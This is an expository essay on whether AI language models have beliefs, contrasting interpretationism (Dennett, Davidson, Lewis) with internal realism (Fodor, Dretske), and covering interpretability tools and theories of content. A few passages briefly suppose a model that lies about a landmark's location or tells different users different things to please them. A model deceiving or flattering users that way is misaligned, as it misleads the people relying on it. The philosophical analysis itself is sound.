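# Interpretationism and internal realism about the mental states of AI systems

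## What it means to say that an AI system believes something

A user asks a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, where the Eiffel Tower is, and the model answers that it is in Paris. When the user asks it to arrange a visit, it books travel to Paris. When the user later says that the tower is in Rome, the model corrects the mistake. Many people would readily say that the model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Philosophers disagree about whether such a statement can be literally true of a machine and about what its truth would require.

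According to interpretationism, the model has the belief if attributing it, along with other beliefs and desires, is part of the best explanation of how the model behaves and would behave. The kind of internal state that produces the behavior does not matter. According to internal realism, the model must also contain a state that represents the tower as being in Paris and that helps to cause the answer, the booking and the correction. A machine that behaved the same way without such a state would lack the belief, even if attributing the belief to it predicted its behavior well.

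Internal realism in this sense is unrelated to Hilary Putnam's doctrine of the same name. Whether an AI system has beliefs is also a separate question from whether it is conscious. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that people who met an advanced alien species could plausibly know that its members had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they had any conscious experience.

The dispute matters in practice because people want to know what AI systems are aiming at. Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that much depends on whether a system believes that a war has broken out or has a war as its goal. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes attributing such states as a way to steer models, predict them and decide when to trust them.

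### Attitudes and their contents

Belief is the standard example of a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss", which express the same proposition. An attribution specifies a subject, an attitude and a content. If Ahmed hopes that there is intelligent life around Alpha Centauri and someone else fears that there is, their attitudes differ but the content is the same.

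An attribution can therefore be wrong about the content or about the attitude. Chalmers observes that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Someone who knew the whole proposition would still need to find out whether the system believed it, wanted it or was supposing it for the sake of argument.

Beliefs ought to match the world, while desires need not, a difference philosophers call direction of fit. A person who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome is mistaken, but a person who wants it to be there only has an unfulfilled wish. Someone who wants an outcome and believes that a certain action would bring it about will typically intend to perform that action, unless a contrary desire outweighs it. On this account, the model wants the user to see the Eiffel Tower, believes that the tower is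 in Paris, and so intends to book travel to Paris. If it came to believe that the tower was in Rome and its desire stayed the same, it should book travel to Rome instead. Because actions depend on both beliefs and desires, a single action rarely reveals a single belief, which makes beliefs hard to attribute. A model that answers "Paris" might believe that the tower is there, or it might believe that the user thinks so and want to agree.

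Belief also comes in degrees, which are expressed numerically as credences. A person with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks there is a one in four chance of rain. Utility is the counterpart for desire, although Chalmers notes that it has no obvious absolute scale and may be only an ordering of preferences.

A person can believe that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. Such a belief is dispositional, meaning that it is inactive most of the time but the right question would bring it to mind. The belief is occurrent when the person is consciously thinking it. Chalmers applies this distinction to neural networks, which include language models. Occurrent attitudes would lie in the activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a given input, and dispositional attitudes would lie in the weights, the numbers that stay fixed after training.

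The match between a model's weights and its dispositional beliefs is useful but rough. A fact that the user mentioned earlier in a conversation is not stored in the weights, yet the model can use it later much as a person uses a standing belief. The weights also cannot hold a separate entry for every dispositional belief, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, and so has infinitely many beliefs.

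### How a language model produces an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out the same wherever that token occurs. A series of layers then revises the vectors using the surrounding text. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe attention as the central innovation of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector at the word "in" can carry information about the tower. Other components, called multi-layer perceptrons, transform the vector at each position, and researchers have linked them to the recall of facts.

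Each component adds its output to the vector it received. The vector at any layer is therefore the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier components, a running total known as the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this lets researchers break the computation into separate contributions and ask what each one did.

The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Paris" gets a high probability, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token. Even the booking is a text command that the model writes and other software carries out.

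Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that there is no reliable way to infer a model's credence in a proposition from the probability it assigns to a token, and the example shows why finding one would be hard. "Paris" shares the available probability with "France" and "the", both of which could begin a correct answer, so a low probability for "Paris" might reflect only the number of ways to say the same thing.

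In pretraining, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts the next token in a vast body of text. Developers then train the network further on sample conversations and human rankings of its answers. Some critics infer from pretraining that a language model only predicts tokens and so cannot reason or believe anything. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. The inference also ignores the later training. Millière and Buckner's reply does not show that any model has beliefs, but it does mean that someone has to examine the trained model to settle the question, because the training objective alone cannot settle it.

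### Four ways of looking inside

Researchers who have a model on their own machines can read and alter every activation, but they can't look up what the numbers mean. Those who work in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behavior by its inner workings, look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that correspond to one concept or property. A direction is a pattern across many numbers that can be present more or less strongly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers also use "feature" for the property in the world, such as being the Golden Gate Bridge, and so blur the difference between a representation and what it represents.

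A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. To study beliefs about landmarks, they could record the activations for thousands of statements about where landmarks are, label each statement true or false, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If it also sorts new statements correctly, the activations carry information about truth, or about something that happened to accompany truth in the examples, but the model may not use that information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists how to reliably separate causal features from merely correlated ones as an open question for probing. Researchers also need to know the right labels in advance, which is easy for landmarks and, Chalmers notes, much harder in realistic cases. It is also unclear how to extend probes from beliefs to goals.

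Researchers test whether the model uses what a probe detects by deliberately changing activations or weights and observing the output. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common version, in which they swap in an activation from a counterfactual input and measure the effect. They might run the model on a sentence about the Colosseum, copy the activations at one layer into a run about the Eiffel Tower, and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, something at that layer affects the answer. But other parts of the network may play the same role, and Barez and colleagues stress that an effect in one setting may not carry over to another. For example, a change that flips the answer might not affect the booking.

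Probes and most interventions require researchers to decide in advance what to look for, but sparse autoencoders do not. Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so examining them one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the first network's activations through a middle layer in which almost every unit is at zero at any given moment. In 2024, researchers applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million such units, with only around a hundred active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable, though the count relied on Claude itself to interpret them. The method produces a long list of candidate features without anyone having to name them beforehand, but Chalmers points out that these are mostly concepts. Units for the Eiffel Tower and for Paris could both be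 active while the model processed a denial that the tower is in Paris. Barez and colleagues add that many of the extracted features may have no causal role or may be artifacts of the method.

Researchers use circuit tracing to reconstruct the path from a model's input to its output. A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out a computation, and the method produces a graph of which ones influenced which. It comes closer than the other tools to showing how a model gets from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris". But the graph may capture only part of the computation, and most current methods explain the choice of only one token, while a booking consists of many. An internal realist wants to know whether the same state lies behind the answer, the booking and the correction, and a graph of the answer alone does not show this.

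All of this work still relies on behavior. Williams and colleagues argue that an inner structure explains something only once researchers have confirmed its role by its effects on the whole system's behavior. So interpretationists and internal realists do not divide neatly into those who use evidence from outside a model and those who use evidence from inside it.

### Predicting well, being true, and what makes it true

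Suppose someone says that the model in the opening example believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. One can ask whether the statement helps to predict what the model will do, whether it is true, and what makes it true if it is. People arguing about AI systems often switch between these questions without saying so.

Whether a belief attribution is true is a separate question from how well it predicts behavior. Treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, may be a very good way to predict its behavior. Instrumentalists accept that such attributions are useful, but some deny that any are strictly true. A true attribution may also be of almost no use for prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of an American who never travels and believes that there is at least one church in Nice,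 and a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet about it. Each has the belief but might never act in a way that shows it.

People can also agree that an attribution is true but disagree about what makes it true. An interpretationist and an internal realist may both say that the model believes the tower is in Paris. The interpretationist means that the best account of the model's actual and possible behavior includes this belief. The internal realist means that the network has a suitable internal state, and would withdraw the claim if it turned out not to have one.

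Which evidence people accept that an AI system believes something depends on what they think makes such a claim true. Millière and Buckner cite the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who hold that the ordinary practice of recognizing that someone has answered a question applies to language models as it does to people, and that it justifies attributing the beliefs and intentions that answering presupposes. On their view, this doesn't require first examining the model's internals. Goldstein and Levinstein, who ask whether the everyday psychology of belief and desire fits language models, focus mostly on inner representations and less on dispositions to act. If a thorough search of a model found no state that tracked where the Eiffel Tower is, they would lose much of their reason for saying that the model believes it is in Paris. Cappelen and Dever could still cite the model's answer, the booking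 and the correction as evidence.

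## Interpretationism: having a belief as being best explained by it

Most versions of interpretationism go back to work by Dennett and the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis in the 1970s and early 1980s. The versions differ most over what evidence an interpreter may use.

### Predicting a chess program

Suppose someone is playing against a chess program and wants to predict its next move. She could use the laws of physics to calculate what every circuit will do, given the computer's physical state. Dennett calls this the physical stance. It would work in principle, but she could never finish the calculation in time. She could instead take the design stance, which means ignoring the circuits, assuming that the program runs as its programmers intended, and working through its instructions. People take this stance when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing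 whether a spring or a battery drives it. The design stance fails if the machine breaks, and it is still far too slow for a good chess program. So she takes the intentional stance and asks what a player who knew the position and wanted to win would do.

*True Believers* (Dennett 1981) describes how to predict a system's behaviour in four steps. The predictor decides to treat the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and purpose, works out what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those desires if those beliefs are true. For example, a chess program knows the rules and the position, and it wants to win. If taking a knight would lead to losing a rook a few moves later, the predictor can expect the program to leave the knight alone.

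Rules about what a system ought to believe and want limit which beliefs and desires the predictor can attribute to it. The predictor should assume that the system believes all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will itself appeal mostly to true beliefs. For instance, a man may believe something false because he correctly believes that a clever friend told him so and did not mean to deceive him. Strange or harmful desires also need a special explanation. The predictor starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, then assumes less rationality as the case requires.

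Dennett then claims that any system whose behavior the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great detail is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He does not think this makes belief subjective. Astrologers also have a strategy for predicting people's behavior. If it worked on some people, they would be "astrological systems", but as far as anyone knows, it works on no one. Whether the intentional stance works on a given machine is likewise a matter of fact that people can be wrong about.

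Dennett has a reply to the objection that physics gives the real explanation and beliefs are only a shortcut. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he imagines a Martian who charts the physical paths that lead to some event, while a human predicts the same event from what people believe and want. The human's success would look like a miracle to anyone without the intentional strategy. Such an observer would miss a pattern that persists through all sorts of small physical disturbances. In 1991, Dennett developed this idea into an account of beliefs as real patterns.

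### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

Davidson approached belief through language. His radical interpreter starts out knowing neither the speakers' language nor what they think. When a speaker says "es regnet" in the rain, she may guess that the words mean that it is raining, but only if she assumes that he has noticed the rain and is reporting it. She could work out his belief from the meaning of his words, or the meaning from his belief, but at the start she knows neither. Davidson concludes in the abstract of *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that her theory must interpret his words and specify some of his beliefs at the same time.

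The interpreter can begin with the principle of charity. She looks for an interpretation on which the speaker is consistent and mostly believes what she herself takes to be true. She needs some such assumption because without it, "es regnet" could just as well mean that the sun is shining, said by someone who is always wrong about the weather.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, similarly asks what a man called Karl believes, wants and means, given all the facts about him as a physical system. Lewis proposes six principles that an answer should satisfy, at least approximately. His version of charity allows for Karl's history by requiring that a single method of learning from evidence would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. If developers had trained a model on text that always put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, this principle would favor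 attributing that mistake to the model.

A second principle, rationalization, requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reason for what he does. Lewis spells this out with decision theory. For each action open to Karl, the interpreter multiplies the value Karl places on each possible outcome by how likely Karl thinks it is, and adds the results to get the action's expected utility. The action Karl performs should have the highest expected utility, or tie for the highest.

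An interpreter also needs charity. Suppose she assigns the model a credence of 0.95 that the tower is in Paris and 0.05 that it is in Rome, and a value of 1 to the user's seeing the tower and 0 to the user's missing it. Booking Paris then has an expected utility of 0.95 and booking Rome 0.05, which explains why the model booked Paris. But she could instead swap the two credences and say that the model wants the user to miss the tower. Booking Paris would still have an expected utility of 0.95, and the model's answer "Paris" would be a lie. Charity counts against this second interpretation because ordinary training text gives the model no reason to think that the tower is in Rome.

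The other four principles mostly concern language. Karl should generally try to speak truthfully and expect the same of others. The meanings of his sentences should follow from reasonably simple rules. His beliefs should normally show in what he could be led to say, unless he has a reason to hide them. They should also be the same whether the interpreter states them in his language or in hers.

Davidson's and Lewis's interpreters start from different evidence. Davidson's interpreter has only the speaker's behavior and its circumstances. The philosopher Alex Byrne notes in *Interpretivism* that she officially also knows which sentences the speaker holds true, but she never needs to look inside his head. Lewis's interpreter has every physical fact about Karl, including the state of each of his parts, their history, what causes what, and what would happen in situations that never arise. For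 a language model, Davidson's interpreter would have the transcripts and a record of the bookings. Lewis's would also have the weights, the activations and the training data, so he could use results from probes and circuit tracing, which Davidson's could not.

These inner facts wouldn't necessarily change Lewis's interpretation. His principles come from common sense, and he keeps specialized scientific findings out of them because he thinks including them would change the subject. The principles refer to Karl's evidence, movements and dispositions to speak, and none of them explicitly requires a particular kind of state in his head. But Lewis does allow the fact that Karl has some states or other with a certain pattern of causes and effects, and an internal realist could build on that.

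### What the biconditional means

Interpretationists connect belief and interpretation with an "if and only if":

*A system believes that p if and only if the best interpretation of its behavior attributes to it the belief that p.*

If this is right, the best interpretation must include all and only the beliefs that the system has. But the statement is empty until someone explains whose interpretation counts, what evidence it is based on and what makes it the best.

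Ordinary users make mistakes, so their opinions cannot settle what a system believes. Byrne, who rejects interpretationism, formulates it as the claim that a subject believes that *p* if and only if a suitably informed Ideal Interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief. The interpreter cannot start out knowing the subject's beliefs, or the claim would be trivial. On Byrne's reading, Dennett's interpreter uses the same unspoken methods as everyone else but never gets tired or misapplies them, while Davidson's works like an anthropologist in a completely unfamiliar land. Both interpreters have beliefs of their own, so the biconditional does not reduce belief to anything else. Byrne does not count Lewis as an interpretationist, because Lewis asks how physical facts determine what a subject, Karl, believes and uses the interpreter only to dramatize the question.

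Byrne also argues that actual behavior is too little evidence of what someone believes. A man out walking sees a rabbit in tall grass, gives no sign of it and forgets it by the end of the walk. He believed that there was a rabbit ahead, but he moved just as he would have if he had missed it. The belief would have shown only if, say, he had met a rabbit hunter and told him. So the interpreter needs to know what people would have done in situations that never came up. Byrne objects that real interpreters know very little of this, and that one who knew all of it would no longer be an idealized version of them.

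Byrne considers his objections conclusive taken together, but he directs them at the interpreter. He leaves open that people's dispositions to behave determine what they believe, and an interpretationist could defend that claim instead. The missing evidence is also easier to get from language models, because researchers can return to the same point in a saved conversation many times and ask a different question each time, which nobody can do with the man on his walk. Researchers can still try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions.

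Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that a good interpretation has accuracy, power and tractability. It should predict correctly, apply to a wide range of situations that one can specify independently, and make its predictions easy to derive. Gravity explains an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground does, because there is no independent way to tell when the apple has that desire. A person's desire for coffee, by contrast, also predicts that she will want less after several cups and may want more tomorrow. Lederman and Mahowald say that treating ELIZA, an early chatbot, as a lookup table, which matches inputs to stored replies, explains its behavior better than attributing beliefs to it, since this also predicts its mistakes. This would be so even though ELIZA might convince someone for an hour that it has beliefs.

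ELIZA's case means that interpretationists can't ignore mechanisms completely. A simple account of the mechanism can beat the account that attributes beliefs. (Whether an enormous lookup table that never made such mistakes would have beliefs is the problem of Blockhead.)

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, defended attributing mental qualities to machines on similar grounds. Lederman and Mahowald quote his two tests from 1979. An attribution is legitimate if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he added that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories. He did not consider it a defect that in some imaginable cases it is unclear whether they apply.

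### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald argue that many interpretationists already have a case for attributing beliefs to language models. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like, it may say that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. The weights and training data fully explain this answer, but nobody can use them to predict it by hand. Someone who assumes the model believes Lu is a French history professor can quickly predict much the same answer. Even if the model makes up that Lu teaches at Harvard, someone who treats this as a belief can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. But if the model's answers about everything were radically inconsistent, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs.

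They expect this case to survive progress in interpretability, just as neuroscience has not shown that people lack beliefs. That seems right as long as explanations of the model's inner workings remain hard to use. It would be less secure if researchers found a short description of the mechanism that predicted the model's errors as well as its successes, as such a description does for ELIZA.

Lederman and Mahowald's main argument concerns names. They argue against a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that language models pass on human text much as libraries and photocopiers do, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopied sentence about Shakespeare refers to him because a person wrote the original. They accept that even a model's new sentences could inherit meaning in this way, because the model reuses human words and has learned from human text how to combine them intelligibly.

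A new name for a new thing is harder to explain. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticized the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although the task required a name that no one had used for him before. In their second example, a model draws a picture with keyboard characters, names parts of it and uses those names to describe the picture. The parts did not exist until the model drew them, so the names cannot have gotten their reference from any earlier text.

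On a standard theory that they take from the philosopher Saul Kripke, whoever introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing. Lederman and Mahowald look for a human who could supply the intention:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training could not, because models without that training would probably manage the task too.
- The developers could not, because two teams might build the same model for different purposes, only one of them as a chatbot.
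- The user might, but the name would seem to refer just as well if a random program had happened to produce the prompt.
- The readers are the most promising candidates. But a theory that relies on them would also give linguistic meaning to the croak of a frog that sounded like "rain" and reliably came the night before rain.

If the model has intentions of its own, the puzzle disappears.

Lederman and Mahowald claim only that this is some evidence for attitudes. A critic can deny that the new names refer to anything, an option they have some sympathy for, or develop a theory of naming that doesn't require intentions. The argument also gives little reason to prefer interpretationism to internal realism, since a model with the right inner states could also intend a name to refer to Robespierre. But interpretationism offers a way to credit the model with that intention without first finding such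 a state.

### Whether models act enough to have desires

Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together to explain actions, so a system that hardly acts gives them little to explain. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (published version 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein reply that producing text can be acting. A person who could only type would still have beliefs and desires.

They cite Mei and colleagues' study of the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. An older version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had already played the responder. It may have been using what it had learned in the other role. But the result also fits the less interesting explanation that earlier text in a conversation changes later output.

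Coding agents, which are language models with access to tools such as code editors, provide better evidence. They break a large task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and try again when a plan fails. An interpretationist can naturally explain this by saying that the agent has beliefs about the code, wants to satisfy the user and intends to follow its current plan. But Goldstein and Levinstein see complications. The user sets the goal, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and Millière has argued that training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. They conclude that the question of action dispositions remains "genuinely open".

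The first two complications are not very damaging. An employee can want to finish a task that her manager chose, and someone who will forget today's events by tomorrow still has beliefs today. Millière's point is more serious because, if the apparent goal is a collection of separate tendencies from training and prompts, attributing a single desire will lead to bad predictions when the prompt changes.

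### Which entity has the attitudes

Shanahan and colleagues point out that slightly rewording a prompt can make a language model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to models. If a model says in one conversation that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and agrees in another that it is in Rome, it is hard to say which it believes.

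One reply is that the beliefs belong to something other than the model as a whole. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session may produce a separate agent. One session may produce an agent that wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry, and another may produce an agent that wants to write a good poem. One could also attribute the attitudes to a persona, such as the helpful assistant, that the model plays across many conversations. The contradiction between the two conversations about the tower would then be like a disagreement between two people.

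However, an interpreter who assigns beliefs to a single conversation can't use them to predict the next one, so the attributions lose some of their predictive power. Attributing the beliefs to a persona restores some of it if the persona behaves similarly across conversations. Neither option helps if the answers also change at random within a conversation. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admitted that he had stated his problem too individualistically, because others of Karl's kind matter too. For a language model, it isn't obvious whether the others of its kind are further conversations, personas or models.

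Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people to achieve it. The shifting answers would then be evidence of lying. The suggestion is testable if someone specifies in advance what would please each user. Otherwise, "it wants to please" can explain any answer and is no better an explanation than the apple's desire to fall. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how stable models' behavior is across prompts, for example whether they keep the same strategies in games.

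### Too many believers

If successful prediction is enough for belief, a thermostat seems to have beliefs. We can predict that it will turn off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough. Dennett accepts the example and says that the strategy also works on clams, lightning, and apple trees, which can be treated as cautious about concluding that it is spring. Many people take this as evidence against the theory.

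Dennett replies that such cases differ from ours in degree. We can already predict what a thermostat does from the design stance, so attributing beliefs to it adds almost nothing, whereas attributing beliefs is the only practical way to predict what people do. A thermostat's beliefs are also barely about anything in particular. If someone connected the same device to a water tank, the state that had meant "the room is too cold" would mean "the tank is too low". Fewer such substitutions are possible for a system with more senses and more ways of acting, so its states are about more specific things. *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a blog post critical of Dennett, reports his view that there is no "magic moment" at which a system becomes a real agent. The post questions whether the intentional stance is best even for chess computers and suggests treating them as machines designed to simulate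 a player.

McCarthy was also willing to ascribe beliefs to the thermostat. He compared excluding it to starting the number system at 2 to convince skeptics that numbers are useful. Often everything people know about a thermostat is easiest to express by saying what it "thinks", even if the person who repairs it needs the other stances. He thought Dennett asked too much by requiring goals, since a system might have beliefs without them. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, defines belief and desire in terms of each other, so that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. McCarthy's view allows a language model to have many beliefs about the Eiffel Tower and no desires, which Stalnaker's definition rules out.

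## Internal realism: having a belief as having the right inner state

Stalnaker and McCarthy disagree about whether beliefs require desires, but neither of them requires anything in particular to be going on inside the believer. Internal realists do, because they think beliefs cause actions.

### Beliefs as causes

Suppose the user tells the model that she wants to see the Eiffel Tower and mentions that her sister lives in Paris. The model books travel to Paris. It may have done so because it believed the tower is there, because it believed the sister lives there, or because of both beliefs. All three explanations predict the booking, but at most one is right.

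An internal realist takes "because" literally. Engineers might say that a bridge fell because a bolt was loose. If the bolt was tight, they are wrong, even if a loose bolt would have brought the bridge down in the same way. Likewise, if no state that stood for the tower's location helped produce the booking, it is false that the model booked Paris because of its belief about the tower.

An interpretationist can try to separate the explanations by asking what the model would have booked if the sister had lived in Lyon. The internal realist can agree that the answer is good evidence. But something in the model must make it book one city rather than the other in that case, and the internal realist thinks the belief is part of whatever does this.

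Jerry Fodor defended this picture, the representational theory of mind, in *Psychosemantics* (1987). To believe that the tower is in Paris is to stand in a particular relation to an inner representation that means the tower is in Paris. To want it to be there is to stand in a different relation to a representation with the same meaning. Thinking consists of such representations causing one another, and they eventually cause actions.

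Fred Dretske pointed out that a meaningful state can cause something without its meaning helping to explain the effect. A soprano's high note can shatter a glass, but the glass would have shattered whatever the word she sang meant. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argues that learning can give meaning a role in explaining behavior. A state that carries information about food can come to control an animal's movements because it carries that information, and its content then helps to explain its effects. Training could do the same for a network if it strengthened a state's effects because the state tracked where things are.

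Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea to show what representations explain. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder by many routes. An explanation in terms of its neurons would differ for each route, but an explanation in which the squirrel represents the feeder's location covers them all. Dennett made a similar point about predicting people, but Yetman also requires the representation to be a working part of the mechanism that moves the squirrel.

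### Strict and weaker versions

Fodor also held that mental representations are built like sentences. On this strict version of internal realism, the belief that the tower is in Paris has a part for the tower and a part for Paris, and the part for the tower also appears in the belief that the tower is made of iron. This would explain why anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. Each belief is also a separate state, which can be active while others are inactive.

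To meet this standard, a network would need a separate state for the tower's location, made of reusable parts. That state could then cause the booking while the state for the sister's address did nothing. The evidence about structure is mixed. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues on a model that had read who lived where. They found states for names, states for countries and a shared pattern of values that matched each name with its country, so they could read off that Greg lived in Italy. That looks like a proposition assembled from parts. But Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse", in which a model that handles "A is B" fails with "B is A". If the model stored "A is B" as a sentence-like belief with reusable parts, one would expect it to handle "B is A" easily. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a network may contain representations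 in several formats, in which case some could be sentence-like and others not.

The weaker version comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state's kind is determined by its role in the system, which consists of its causes, its effects and its interactions with other states. On this view, the model believes that the tower is in Paris if it has a state, or a set of states, that tends to result from reading about the tower, that combines with a request to see the tower to produce a booking for Paris, and that leads the model to correct a user who says Rome. The state can be spread over thousands of units that also do other things, and can be more like a map than a sentence. This requirement is still stronger than the interpretationist's, because the role includes relations among inner states. A machine that looked up all its replies in an enormous table could behave the same way without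 any state that played this role.

Without some limit, the weaker version would require almost nothing. Yetman quotes William Ramsey's complaint that people who study networks count practically any causal step between input and output as a representation. The representational theory of mind then becomes the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". Yetman instead requires that the system be able to use the state as a guide to what the state represents. For example, a person who can use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk is not using it as a guide to Toronto.

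### Can a network store beliefs separately?

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon used the strict version to challenge the existence of beliefs. They argued that everyday psychology is committed to "propositional modularity", meaning that beliefs are functionally discrete, have contents and cause other attitudes and actions. They then trained a small network to judge whether sixteen simple statements, such as "dogs have fur", were true. Training adjusted the same connections for all sixteen, and they could find no part of the network that stored one statement and not the others. When they trained a second network on the same statements plus one more, its connections differed throughout. They concluded that it made no sense to ask which stored statement had caused a particular answer.

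If human memory works like that network, people have no beliefs, a position known as eliminativism. If people do have beliefs, such networks are not good models of human memory. Whatever is true of people, a language model has no beliefs if belief requires modularity and the model stores everything as that small network did.

Defenders of connectionism, the program of modeling thought with such networks, have two main replies. One is that everyday psychology includes no claim about how brains store beliefs. People attributed beliefs to one another long before they had any view about this, and they would hardly stop if memory turned out to be spread out. This reply gives up the strict version of internal realism and leaves open whether to accept the weaker version or interpretationism.

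The other reply keeps the requirement of separate states but looks for them in patterns of activation instead of in single units or connections. Two patterns can share every unit and still have different effects. Yetman notes that networks can encode more features than they have dimensions by overlapping them. Two overlapping patterns are functionally discrete if researchers can change the effects of one without changing those of the other, which they can test. Stich later described the argument as directed at "certain sorts of connectionist models", and it does not apply to a network in which researchers find separate states.

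### How a state comes to be about the Eiffel Tower

Both versions of internal realism require a state with the right content, so they need an account of what gives a state its content. Goldstein and Levinstein apply the leading theories of content to language models and argue that the models do well on all of them.

Informational theories start from the way smoke carries information about fire. For Dretske, a state carries the information that *p* only if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of *p* given the state is 1. This seems to rule out error. He therefore ties a state's content to the information it carries at the end of a learning period, so that it can later occur when *p* is false. Other theorists require only that the state make *p* more likely. Yetman uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

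*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*)

*H*(*X*) is the entropy of *X*, a measure of how uncertain *X* is, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the entropy of *X* that remains once *Y* is known. Suppose that half the statements in a set are true, and that a state in the model is on for 90 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones. Knowing whether the state is on reduces the entropy of a statement's truth value from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the state carries about 0.53 bits of information about truth.

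Researchers use probes to look for this kind of information, but a state can easily carry it about more than one thing. The state in the example might carry just as much information about whether a statement appears in an encyclopedia. Also, no state can carry mutual information about a fixed fact, such as the tower's being in Paris, because a fact that doesn't vary has no entropy. Researchers therefore have to ask whether a state tracks location or truth across many statements.

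According to causal theories, a state represents whatever causes it in the right way. Zebras cause thoughts about zebras, but mules painted with stripes can cause them too. Fodor argues that the thoughts are not also about mules, since painted mules cause them only because zebras do, and not the other way round.

A model that has only read text has no direct contact with the Eiffel Tower. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the tower caused people to write about it, and this writing shaped the model. They add that a barometer reading can represent a coming storm although neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Many models now also take in images. The length of the causal chain seems less of a problem than the number of things along it that the model's state could be about. The state responds to the tower only because it responds to sentences about the tower,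 so Fodor's test might make it a thought about sentences. Human vision raises the same difficulty, since zebras affect our eyes only through light, but few people conclude that we think only about light.

Teleological theories explain what a state represents by what the state is for. Toads have a perceptual state that fires in response to small, dark, moving things. Natural selection favored this state because it helped toads catch flies, so on these theories it represents small, dark, moving things. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a similar process, because it favors weights that reduce prediction error. They consider it irrelevant that mutations are random and changes to weights are not, since both processes create a difference between working normally and working abnormally.

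Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that training could favor states that represent the world because such states make the next word easier to predict. That is plausible, but it doesn't show what a given state represents. A state that tracked where writers say the tower is would have reduced prediction error about as much as one that tracked where it actually is, and would have done better where writers make mistakes.

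According to structural theories, a representation mirrors the structure of what it represents, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 sixty pairs of color codes and names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colors from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 percent of the time, against 13 percent when the pairs were random. It did just as well, at 36 percent, when they changed all the pairs in a way that kept the relations between the colors but made it unlikely that the model had memorized the pairs.

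These results are about the model's answers, so they are only indirect evidence of structure inside it. Abdou and colleagues looked inside text-only models and found that the similarities between their vectors for color words partly match the similarities people see between colors. But Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone does not determine content, because quite different things can have the same structure.

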